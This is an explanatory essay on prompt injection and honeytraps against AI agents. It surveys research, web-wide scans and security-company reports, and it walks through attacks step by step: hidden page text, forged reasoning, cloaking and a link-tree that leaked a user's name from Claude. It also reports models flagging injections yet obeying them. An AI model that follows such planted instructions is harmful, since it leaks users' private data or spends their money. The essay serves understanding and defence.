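# Prompt injection and honeytraps against deployed AI agents: the first cases and what they suggest about attack and defence

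## How text that an agent reads can take control of it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude that continues a text one word fragment at a time. The attacker writes text that the model will read while working, phrased to make it do what the attacker wants. When models only produced text, a successful attack usually led to an embarrassing answer. Attacks became more dangerous when companies connected models to browsers, mailboxes, command lines and payment services.

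A language model with such connections is an AI agent, which can browse, run code, send messages and make payments as well as write. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) lists an agent's usual parts, including the model, a planning routine, a memory and a layer that carries out tool calls. The vulnerability starts with the results of those calls, which Chu notes typically go back into the model's input "without explicit trust marking".

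### One hotel search, step by step

In an invented example, a traveller asks an agent to compare three hotels in Lisbon for a weekend in May and recommend one. The agent can open web pages, and it can also read and send the traveller's email because it had to find a flight confirmation there last week.

Before the model runs, the software around it assembles a text from the standing instructions of the company that runs the agent, a description of the tools, and the traveller's request. This text is the context, the single sequence from which the model works. The model continues it with a request to open the first hotel's page. The model can't open anything, so the software fetches the page, turns it into text and adds that text to the end of the context. Then the model runs again over the whole sequence. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), a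 set of tests on copies of sites such as Amazon and Gmail, describes the same loop. At every step the agent receives the user's task, the history so far and the current state of the browser in one observation, and returns one action.

The second hotel's page contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background. Human visitors don't notice it, but the conversion to text keeps the words and drops the colour. The paragraph, written for AI assistants, claims that the traveller also wants the latest booking confirmation in the mailbox forwarded to a certain address so that the hotel can match the price. The context now holds both the traveller's request and a stranger's, a few thousand words apart in the same sequence. If the model's next output is a call to the mail tool, the software executes it like any other call. The traveller gets a comparison of three hotels and may never learn about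 the email.

In security research, the payload is the part of a planted text that describes what the attacker wants done, which here is the forwarding. Sending private data to an attacker is called exfiltration.

### From a translation trick to attacks at a distance

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and answer with a joke phrase, and GPT-3 followed it. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day after Goodside posted the examples, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

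Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a program inserts whatever a visitor types as a user name directly into a database command, an attacker can type in a command, such as one that deletes a table. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix in language models. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In April 2023 he added a note to his original post saying that keeping instructions and untrusted text separate looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

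Goodside typed his trick into the prompt himself. This is direct prompt injection, where the attacker has access to the model's input. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone other than the user places instructions in material that the model will later retrieve, so that the model serves the attacker instead of the user. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. When a user opened the chat sidebar beside a web page, text hidden from the user on that page affected the model. The other routes they listed were pages that an attacker pushes up the search rankings, code in public repositories, and emails, which arrive without anyone having to look for them. A short planted text could also direct the model to fetch a longer one.

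With agents, "prompt injection" nearly always means the indirect form. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker forbids. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as merely embarrassing for the model vendor. But in the hotel case the traveller loses the booking confirmation, while the vendor loses nothing.

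### Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

Language models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but this also means they may follow instructions in a web page they read. Conventional computers have the same weakness. In *AI Injection Attacks*, Eric Lawrence, who worked on Microsoft's Defender security software but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, which let generations of attackers pass off data as code. Processor makers eventually added a feature that marks regions of memory as not executable. Lawrence says he doesn't know whether a language model could have an equivalent.

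Instead, the provider's software labels each stretch of the context with role tags: one for the company's standing instructions, another for the user, another for the model's own reasoning, and another for the output of tools. Users and web pages can't normally insert genuine tags, because the software neutralises any that appear in their text. Training is supposed to teach the model that text inside user tags carries authority and that text inside tool tags is only information. But the tags are part of the same sequence as the text they label, and they affect the model only as much as it learned in training to follow them. No mechanism prevents the model from treating words inside tool tags as a command.

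Chu describes the intended order of authority as a hierarchy that runs from the developer through the operator and the user down to the environment, and calls the failure to enforce it "principal trust inversion". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, goes further towards explaining the failure, which Chu's term only names. It starts from two ways a model could resist the paragraph on the hotel page. The model could recognise the paragraph as tool output, which has no authority to give commands, and resist it however it was worded. Or it could match the paragraph to attacks it met in training, in which case a new wording might get through. Testing the model on a fixed list of known attacks wouldn't show which of the two it was doing.

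### What the role confusion experiments measured

To tell them apart, Ye and colleagues needed to measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. They took ordinary web text with no particular speaker, wrapped the same passages in each of five role tags, ran them through a model and trained a simple classifier, a "role probe", to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages are identical, the probe can learn only the trace that the tag leaves. For a token *t* (a word or word fragment) with internal state *h<sub>t</sub>*, one of its scores is

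CoTness(*t*) = P(CoT | *h<sub>t</sub>*),

the probability which the probe gives to the reasoning role. CoT stands for chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. Userness and Toolness are the matching scores for user text and tool output.

They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored 85% on CoTness with the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags, which labelled the reasoning as the user's. The probe had learned only from tags, yet writing style alone was enough to produce a high score. The pattern held across 200 conversations and four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. Text in the style of a user kept a Userness of 76 to 88% inside tool tags, where a model that relied on the tags would have scored near zero. In the hotel page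 example, the stranger's request is likewise correctly labelled as tool output but registers as a request from the traveller.

The researchers then built an attack to exploit the effect. They had a second language model write fake reasoning, in the style of the target model, which concluded that a harmful request was permissible. They put this reasoning in the user's message, a direct injection, and tested it on a standard set of 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models had complied with 0 to 4% of the requests when these were sent alone or with standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, the attack success rate, here the share of requests for which the model gave the harmful answer, averaged about 60%. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the user's green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

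The decisive comparison was "destyling", in which the second model rewrote each forgery to keep the argument but remove the verbal habits of the target's reasoning. Both versions mean the same thing to a human reader, so a model that treated the forgery as an outsider's claim should have responded to both alike. Instead, destyling cut the attack success rate from 61% to 10% and the CoTness of the forged text from 79% to 29%. In a finer breakdown on one model, turning the clipped syntax into normal prose lowered the success rate to 26%, and replacing the single stock phrase "The user" lowered it to 42%.

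Ye and colleagues hid text in 100 Wikipedia pages and asked an agent with a command line and a file of credentials to summarise each page. A plain fake command to send the file away worked in 0 to 2% of attempts, except on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. Adding a paragraph of forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56 and 70%. The judging model counted any attempt to send the file as a success, whether or not the file arrived.

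The last test used an ordinary injected command without forged reasoning and varied only its framing, using 212 templates that made different plain-text claims about who was speaking. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when the command had the lowest Userness and 70% of the time when it had the highest. Userness can be measured before the model writes anything, so it can be used to predict how likely the agent is to comply.

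Destyling is an intervention, so it gives strong evidence that style matters. The agent result is closer to a correlation, although it persisted when the researchers controlled for the role that each template claimed. The probes cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, well below the size of leading systems. In a plain-language write-up dated June 2026, Ye and colleagues say that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to treat anything that resembles their own reasoning as suspect, without getting any better at identifying where text comes from. They may well be right, but outsiders can't check this with a probe, because that requires access to a model's internals.

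### Traps that give no orders

A honeytrap is a page, file or service built to attract an agent so that what the agent does there, in pursuit of its own task, serves the trap's owner. It lures or misleads the agent, whereas an injection gives the agent commands. Suppose the hotel page had no hidden paragraph and instead showed its prices only to visitors who first entered a full name, an employer and travel dates. The agent would fill in the form because the traveller wants the price. Nobody would have overridden the traveller's request, and a model with flawless role perception would still be vulnerable, because a honeytrap's false information is presented as information rather than as a command.

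*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, uses "trap" more broadly for any content designed to "manipulate, deceive, or exploit visiting agents", including injections. The Decoder's article *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* lists the paper's six categories, which target an agent's perception, reasoning, memory and actions, the interactions between agents, and the human supervisor. One co-author says that every category has a documented proof of concept, which shows that an attack can work but not that it has claimed a victim.

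Some attacks fall between the two. Web agents often work from a numbered list of a page's links and buttons, and many number them in order of appearance. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows how an attacker can predict a chosen button's number and falsify the page data to match, so that the agent clicks the button. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, his running notes on the subject, Willison uses "confused environment attack" for a case from August 2026 in which a coding agent ran hostile code without obeying any planted instruction.

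The mildest traps are hard to tell from marketing. Ye and colleagues suggest that an enthusiastic product page could make a shopping agent more likely to buy, even if the page contains no instructions. Their early tests had mixed results. They report that text can shift a model's trust or scepticism, but cockroaches on a food page did not put agents off buying.

### What a harmful attack needs

Planted text does harm only if it reaches an agent, the agent complies, the agent has the power to do damage, and the attacker gains from it.

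An attacker can reach an agent without owning a website. Lawrence finds it inadequate to restrict agents to reputable sites, since those sites are full of comments, advertisements and snippets from elsewhere. The *TRAP* benchmark used copies of Amazon, LinkedIn and four other services because strangers can write reviews, posts and profiles there. Attackers can also plant material in forms other than sentences on the page. *LoginTrap* (2026) reviews attacks that arrive through page markup, pop-ups, banners and advertisements. Still, agents with access to anything worth taking will never read most of the text on the web, and how often people plant such instructions has to be measured.

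Agents obey injected commands only some of the time. The same command succeeded in 2% or 70% of attempts, depending on how the model represented it internally. A model's output also varies from run to run, so a page that fails to take control of an agent on one visit may succeed on another.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test of an agent's power to do damage that a user can apply without knowing anything about the model. It has three parts: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can make an agent that combines all three steal data. The hotel agent combines them through its mailbox, its browser and its ability to send mail. Removing its ability to send mail would not be enough, because it could still send data through the browser by requesting a web address that contains the stolen words, loading an image from such an address,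 or showing the user a link to click. By mid-2025, Willison had collected dozens of demonstrations against commercial products. He observes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route used to send the data out, which left the model as easy to trick as before.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, not for other kinds of damage. An agent that can pay bills or delete files can do harm after reading a page with malicious instructions, even if it has no private data or outgoing channel. Removing one of the trifecta's three elements also makes an agent less useful. Lawrence gives the example of a user who wants a restaurant booked, flowers ordered and a reminder emailed to his wife. An agent without access to his accounts can do none of these. Designs such as CaMeL, which limit what a deceived agent can do, try to preserve more of that usefulness.

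An injection attack can be cheap without being profitable. Greshake and colleagues argued in 2023 that injection would attract criminals because it takes little skill or money and almost no knowledge of the model. But whoever receives the traveller's booking confirmation still has to turn it into money, perhaps with a convincing phone call about a failed payment, and could not know in advance whose agent would open the page. It is much easier for a hotelier who only wants his own hotel at the top of the comparison. He profits as soon as the traveller books, and he needs neither access to the mailbox nor a way to send the data out.

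## Instructions planted on the public web

Many web pages contain hidden text for AI assistants, like the line a hotelier might hide on his own page. Two groups of researchers have counted such pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month.

### Two searches of the same archive

Google published its results in April 2026. Its researchers first searched for phrases common in injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or an opening addressed to any AI reading the page. Most of the matches were harmless quotations in research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google's language model Gemini then classified the intent of each suspicious passage and checked whether it fit the page's subject. Human reviewers went through the classified results.

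Most of the injections Google's researchers found were mild. Site authors had hidden jokes that change an assistant's tone, requests that AI summaries include some useful context, promotions for their own businesses, and instructions telling AI crawlers to stay away. Only a small number of injections tried to steal data, and the one Google shows is a site author's experiment. The researchers saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security specialists had published in 2025. Several sites carried commands to delete every file on the user's machine, but Google thinks these are unlikely to succeed.

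Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It takes this as a sign of growing interest among attackers and expects more and better attacks as agents become more valuable targets. But it didn't publish the number of pages or sites, and if the starting number was small, one person with a large website could have produced the whole increase.

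Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the numbers missing from Google's post in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is a named server, such as the one behind a shop's website). They compiled 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection from earlier research and known attacks, many of them made by swapping synonyms into known patterns. Searching every page for these phrases gave 27,860 candidates. Software grouped the near-identical ones, and two reviewers then decided whether each text worked as an instruction to a machine or only quoted or explained one. They confirmed 12,075 injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

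That is about 8 pages in every million, or one host in 87,000. An agent opening pages at random would encounter an injection about once in every 124,000 pages. Agents probably favour well-known sites, though, where the risk is lower still. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains, with injections concentrated among sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job listings, shopping and web hosting were exceptions, with raised rates even on some popular sites.

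The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, which scan internet addresses and so find servers that no page links to. The results brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. These additions can't be included in the rate because the researchers searched the two services only for matches and had no count of pages without injections.

They also add less variety than the jump from 285 hosts to 2,042 suggests. One text, an order to return a fixed phrase indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts. An HTTP header named X-LLM appears on 1,017. (HTTP headers are technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and browsers don't display.) The two counts are so close that they probably cover the same servers, in which case one operator or one piece of software may account for about half the hosts in the study.

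### Who plants them, and why

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of all cases. Versions of a template differ only in details, such as the subject of a story the machine is asked to tell. The most common template asks for a series of random numbers and appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Four of the ten most common templates each appear on only one host, which repeats the text on hundreds of pages, so the number of hosts is often a better guide than the number of injections to how many people are planting them.

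Site operators had planted 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Another 17.6% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. The *TRAP* benchmark assumed that strangers would leave instructions on somebody else's well-known site. Such cases make up less than a fifth of the scan's findings, although the archive leaves out most of the social networks where strangers write the most.

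Operators who plant instructions on their own sites are usually trying to keep machines from copying the content. Operators can also use a file called robots.txt to ask bots to keep out, but AI agents don't consistently respect it. An injection is a cruder way to make the same request, or to punish bots that ignored it.

The counts by purpose fit this explanation. More than half of the injections in the combined data, 8,894, are meant to spoil the machine's output, mostly with nonsense or endless repetition. Another 4,093 forbid the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 are meant to make an AI reveal itself, for instance by putting a certain word in its reply to a sign-up form. (One injection can count under several purposes.) Khodayari and colleagues class spoiling output as offensive, but they also name crawlers and scrapers as its main targets, and a site owner who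 feeds random numbers to a scraper would probably call it defence.

Attempts to gain an advantage are less common. The study counts 1,521 injections written to promote a product, secure citation as an authority or obtain favourable reviews, including 48 on behalf of job candidates. Destructive commands appear in 157 injections on 24 hosts. Only 13 injections, on 10 hosts, are meant to extract secrets.

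Google found a hidden instruction, meant to deter AI readers, that could do more harm than spoiling a summary. It sends them to a separate page whose server streams text without end, so the page never finishes loading. An agent that follows the instruction may wait until its software gives up, or waste computing time processing the text. The site's owner gains at most a reduction in visits from crawlers.

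About 70% of the injections in the larger dataset are in places that browsers never display, such as HTTP headers, comments in a page's source code, and the structured descriptions that sites supply to search engines. Page styling hides others, using text that matches the background colour, tiny letters or a position off the screen, which brings the hidden share to 87%. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, they found only 236 injections that a human visitor could see. Another 1,583 had disappeared or no longer showed up.

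About half of the injections are in headers, which an agent never receives if its software passes on only the words of a page. Many of the injections are therefore weaker than they look. Much of the material is also old. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had stored a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection. Those injections predate OpenAI's release of its ChatGPT agent in 2025, so they are very unlikely to have been written with an assistant that has a payment card in mind.

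### How often models complied

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether these texts work. They drew 100 different injections at random from their collection, each with the page it appeared on, and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising.

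| Page format | What the model receives | Runs in which it complied | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words without any markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | An outline of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The source code, including styling and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The source code together with the HTTP headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

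Small models reading plain text complied most often, in 8% of runs. Other groups complied in 2.4 to 3.4% of their plain-text runs. Closed models, which include OpenAI's GPT models, complied in 5 of 800 runs across all formats.

The researchers explain the effect of format by what happens to hidden text. In source code, a paragraph set in zero-size letters appears alongside the styling that hides it, which gives the model a clue that something is wrong. Converting the page to plain text removes the styling, so the paragraph looks like any other, as happened with the white letters on the hotel page.

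Errors account for only a little of the gap. Long source code overflowed the context of some models, and a model that produces no answer can't comply, but leaving out the failed runs raises the rate for HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still far below the 3.9% for plain text. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. An injection may have less influence when it makes up a smaller part of a long input, and a snapshot of the rendered page may leave out some of the hidden text. The four formats differ in clues, length and content all at once, so the test can't separate these causes. The 3.9% may also understate the danger in plain text. If the sample included injections from headers, those can't have reached the model in that format, so the ones that did reach it must have worked more often.

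Closed models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their runs, and small models did so in about 5%. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction but obeyed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

Ye and colleagues also had little success with plain fake commands until they added forged reasoning. So the low compliance here mostly reflects how crude the planted texts are. A model that ignores a demand for random numbers might still follow an instruction written by someone who had studied that model. The models in this test only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the results don't show whether a model that followed a planted instruction to write nonsense would also have followed one to send an email or delete a file.

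### Payloads aimed at money and damage

Three security companies have published more alarming examples. Anyone who opened the pages while they were online could check these examples. But all three companies sell protection against this kind of attack, which gives them a reason to describe text on a page as an attack in progress.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by the research group of Palo Alto Networks, appeared in March 2026 and presents twelve cases. Five concern money or destruction in the plainest sense: 

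- an order to subscribe to a paid plan
- a donation through a payment link
- a purchase of running shoes
- a transfer of $5,000 through PayPal
- an instruction to delete a database

A sixth combines a command to erase the whole file system with one that crashes the computer by starting processes until it runs out of resources. Unit 42 ranks severity by what the attacker intended, because defenders seldom learn which attacks succeed. A one-line comment about deleting a database therefore rates as critical even if no model would act on it.

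The most professional case Unit 42 describes was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its page held 24 injections meant to make an AI ad checker approve it. They used different disguises, including text in several languages, encoded text, and text that a script assembles only after the page loads, so that one might get past a filter that stopped the others. Despite this effort, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an ad checker in use, and it doesn't show an agent obeying any of the other payloads either.

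Forcepoint, another security company, published a similar list in April 2026, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. The ten texts include a PayPal transfer, a donation link, a command to delete what looks like a backup directory, and a request for a secret API key (a password that one program uses to access another). Others hardly look criminal, such as a request for a poem about corn and an instruction to scatter the word "cows" through the summary. The text that requests the API key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag". Players hunt for flags in hacking contests, so this page may well be a puzzle whose maker wanted to stop people from solving it with a chatbot.

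Sewani infers from wording shared between sites that organised groups are using common tools. Khodayari and colleagues found the same repetition on a much larger scale but no evidence of coordination. People copying a phrase from a blog post would also produce repeated wording. Forcepoint later called the ten payloads "working attacks" in an explainer for customers, but Sewani's analysis shows only the text of each payload and where it was hidden, not that any agent carried one out.

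The lists also overlap, since Unit 42 and Forcepoint both report the $5,000 transfer on the same website. Sewani takes the exact amount and the step-by-step directions as proof of an attack ready for use. But the account that would receive the money has "shifty" in its name, which would fit a joke at least as well as a real attack.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the summer of 2026, describes a payment scam. Somebody built a documentation site for a Python library that doesn't exist and filled it with search terms so that developers or their agents would find it when looking for help with an error. The site claims, in hidden text and in a structured description meant for search engines, that buying a $3 licence key will fix the error. Human visitors also see the demand for a fee. An agent can pay by card or in cryptocurrency, and after a cryptocurrency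 payment the page generates a fake key. Ten code repositories under one account lead to similar sites.

This scam resembles a honeytrap more than most of the texts in the scans do. It presents the payment as a step in the user's task rather than telling the agent to drop the task for something absurd, so an agent that pays does so to finish the job.

Zscaler gave an agent tools for browsing and paying, set no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a closed test environment with no real money. Four of the models (15%) paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler reports only one verdict per model, so the results don't show how often each model would pay over repeated runs.

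A second site in the report imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contains instructions for AI systems to rank it as the official address. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when Zscaler supplied no other page.

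Outside the sandbox, Zscaler found no agent that had paid. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in amounts larger than the site's price, and Zscaler thinks the payments may come from earlier attacks. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Zscaler's research director, Amit Banker, suspects the scammer set the price at a few dollars to avoid triggering fraud alerts or exceeding agents' spending limits. If he is right, victims could also overlook the loss, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that nobody has paid.

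Zscaler nevertheless writes that its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". An entry in a public database of AI incidents, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), goes further and describes unauthorised payments and financial losses for users as having happened. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated", and Zscaler's own report describes no such losses.

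### What the searches miss

Both scans looked for known phrases, which affected the kinds of injection they found as well as the number. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections openly try to replace the model's task, and conclude that attackers rarely use subtle persuasion. But most of the phrases they searched for were open attempts of this kind, such as orders to forget earlier commands. An injection that read like a polite note from the user would not have matched, and the role confusion experiments suggest that text in the style of a user is more dangerous than an explicit override. Google's finding that attacks are crude has the same weakness. The scans give good evidence that crude injections are common among those they could find, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

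Khodayari and colleagues say their search for phrases may miss injections that are in other languages, use disguised wording or appear inside an image. Some of the tricks on the advertisement page, such as encoding the text or assembling it after the page loads, would also hide an injection from a search of stored source code. Results also depend on where researchers look. In Unit 42's data, plain visible text was the most common way to deliver an injection, at 37.8% of cases, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of theirs were visible.

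Common Crawl leaves out much of what agents read. It skips pages behind logins and sites that disallow crawling, which together include most of social media. People have observed injections there too, and Google plans to study them separately. Skipping sites that disallow crawling probably also leaves out some of the site owners most hostile to AI crawlers. Common Crawl doesn't cover email either, which an attacker can send directly to a chosen person's agent instead of waiting for the agent to visit a page.

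Because of these gaps, 8 pages per million is a minimum for the part of the web that the archive covers, and it doesn't apply to mailboxes or private accounts. The archive's crawler also stores only the version of a page that the server sends it, and a server can send a different version to an AI agent.

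## A website built to draw secrets out of Claude

In July 2026 Ayush Paul built a website for a fake coffee shop that served AI agents a different version of the page from the one people saw. When Claude, Anthropic's assistant, opened the site, it gave away its user's name, home city and employer. The user was Paul himself, so the attack harmed nobody.

### How the choice of a link gave away a name

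Claude's ordinary chat combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta. It keeps memories of earlier conversations, it reads pages written by strangers, and it sends information out whenever it requests a page, because the site's server receives the requested address. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb points out that Claude's tool could only fetch pages, not submit anything to them, and that fetching was all Paul needed.

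Anthropic had prepared for the simplest attack of this kind, in which a page contains instructions for Claude to add private details to the end of a web address and open it. Willison (2026) explains that the page-fetching tool accepted only exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. The tool therefore rejected any address Claude had composed itself, even if the page had fooled the model.

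But the tool also opened links on pages it had already fetched, presumably so that Claude could get from a shop's home page to its menu. Paul used this by writing a link for every possible answer and letting Claude pick the true one. Claude's choice could then reveal information about the visitor, even though Paul wrote the links before knowing anything about that person.

Paul's site claimed that Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from abuse, required AI assistants to identify themselves by their user's name. It also claimed that the limits of Claude's tool meant Claude would have to find the user's profile one letter at a time. The page had a link for each letter of the alphabet. The link for the first letter led to a page with a link for each possible second letter, and so on. The site generated these pages on demand, according to White Cloud Security, a security company. Paul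 could then read the name in the server's ordinary log of requested pages.

A choice among 26 equally likely links carries log<sub>2</sub> 26, or about 4.7, bits. Ten such choices carry about 47 bits, enough to pick out one of the 141 trillion possible strings of ten letters. A single page could not list them all, but nested pages show Claude only 26 links at a time, and it can spell out a ten-letter name in ten page visits.

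An attacker could shorten the route by providing a link for every pair of letters, which takes 676 links and halves the number of visits. A list of a thousand large employers needs only one visit, and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user has ever mentioned an illness, needs only two links. Even if Claude becomes suspicious and stops after five letters, the attacker still has those five.

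The page was an injection because it gave Claude directions, and it was also a honeytrap because it presented the login as a step towards the page the user wanted to see. The fake Python library in Zscaler's report presented its licence fee in much the same way. Part of the page's story was true, since Claude's tool couldn't have sent the whole name at once.

Paul took three facts, but an assistant's memory can hold much more. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes how an attacker could also reach Claude's history and memory through a link that opens a chat with hidden instructions already in the message box. It lists business strategy, finances and health concerns as examples of what the attacker could find.

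Anthropic confirmed the problem and fixed it by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. According to Willison, the company paid Paul no reward because it said it had already found the flaw itself. If so, it knew about the flaw but had not yet fixed it when Paul reported it. The fix also prevents Claude from following links through a site for users with honest requests.

dyb argues that Anthropic closed this channel without removing the condition behind it, and that seems right. Claude still chooses which search result to open. An attacker with several pages among the results could in principle learn something from that choice, although he would have to get every page into the search index beforehand and couldn't generate the next one on demand. Paul's demonstration shows that the route worked. It doesn't show how often Claude would have gone along with the login story,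 or whether anyone else had used it.

### Showing the trap only to Claude

Every program that requests a web page sends a short label, called a user agent, that identifies it. Claude's tool includes "Claude-User" in its label. Paul's server checked for that name and showed the login story only to visitors that sent it. This is cloaking, an old trick that spammers use to show a search engine one page and human visitors another.

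A user who visits a cloaked site to find out why Claude is opening so many pages won't see the text that Claude read. A security company's scanner won't see it either, unless it imitates Claude. The two searches of Common Crawl would have missed the text for the same reason.

Someone who suspects this simple form of cloaking can expose it by sending a request with Claude's label. But Franklin and colleagues cite work by Zychlinski (2025) on servers that check for several other signs of an agent, including its network address, traces left by browser-automation software and its behaviour on the page. When such a server detects an agent, it can return a page that looks identical to the human version but contains different text. To get that page, a tester would have to imitate all of these signs at once.

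Franklin and colleagues also note that rules requiring agents to identify themselves would make cloaking easier. Accurate identification lets site owners decide which agents to admit, but it also lets attackers learn which model is reading. Paul could write a story about the limits of Claude's tool because he knew that only Claude would see it.

### Six kinds of trap

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin et al., 2026) sorts traps into six categories by the part of an agent's work they target. Paul's site combined two of them, content injection (the cloaking) and behavioural control (the leak).

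| Category | What it targets | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception: what the agent takes in | Instructions in a part of the page that browsers don't display | Demonstrated repeatedly |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning: what it concludes | Loaded or authoritative wording that tilts a summary in a product's favour | Demonstrated for models' judgements, less so for deliberate traps |
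| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False records in a database that the agent consults | Demonstrated in research systems and on Claude |
| Behavioural control | Action: what it does with its tools | A page that gets the agent to send out private data | Demonstrated, including on commercial products |
| Systemic | Many agents reacting to one another | A forged financial report that makes trading agents all sell at once | Mostly conjecture, with some simulations |
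| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising the agent | Technical summaries that a tired reviewer approves without understanding | Mostly conjecture, with one related incident |

As evidence for content injection, Franklin and colleagues cite a test on 280 web pages by Verma and Yadav (2025). Instructions hidden in the pages' code changed 15 to 29% of the summaries, depending on the model. Khodayari and colleagues measured a much lower rate, 3.9%, with injections collected from real sites, but the two tests used different texts and different definitions of success.

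Semantic manipulation is harder to assess because it gives no command that an agent could be caught obeying. Franklin and colleagues cite a study in which agents shopping for groceries on a budget chose less nutritious food after reading distressing stories. Ye and colleagues, however, found that cockroaches on a food page didn't deter agents from buying. Context clearly can influence a model's choices, but it is much less certain that a seller can reliably control the direction of that influence.

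Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes a recent test of an attack meant to make Claude Opus 4.7 save false information about its user to memory. The attack succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. In all ten, the model either noted a possible injection or questioned whether it should store the memories, so recognising the attack was not enough to stop it. A false memory can also affect conversations after the visit that created it.

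The evidence for the last two categories, systemic and human-in-the-loop traps, is much weaker. The Decoder reports Franklin's claim that every category has a proof of concept, but the paper is more cautious, describing these two as "a more theoretical attack surface" that the researchers expect to emerge as agents become more common.

Franklin and colleagues' main precedent for a systemic trap is the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which involved no language models. One large automated sale set off rapid trading between other programs. The closest experiment they cite is a simulation by Gu and colleagues (2024), in which a manipulated image placed in one agent's memory spread from agent to agent until nearly all of them misbehaved. For traps aimed at the supervisor, they cite an incident report about hidden text on a page that made AI summarisers present ransomware commands as instructions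 for fixing a problem. The report shows how an agent could pass an attack on to a person, but not that a trap can wear down a reviewer's attention. Franklin and colleagues say that deliberately targeting supervisors through a compromised agent is largely unexplored.

Even a well-supported category can include some guesses. Franklin and colleagues describe one attack as "more hypothetical", in which an attacker splits a command into harmless pieces, leaves them in different documents and waits for several cooperating agents to put them together.

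### Where the 86% and 80% figures come from

*AI Agent Traps* contains no experiments of its own, but two of its figures have been widely repeated: traps take partial control of agents in up to 86% of cases, and attacks succeed more than 80% of the time.

The first comes from *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of injections against agents that operate websites. *WASP* reports that simple attacks written by people "partially succeed" in up to 86% of cases, meaning that they diverted the agent but did not necessarily get it to do what the attacker wanted. The agents often failed to complete the attacker's goal, which the paper calls "security by incompetence". *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a paper on social engineering against web agents, gives the full range as 16 to 86%, but calls these attack success rates without saying that the success was partial.

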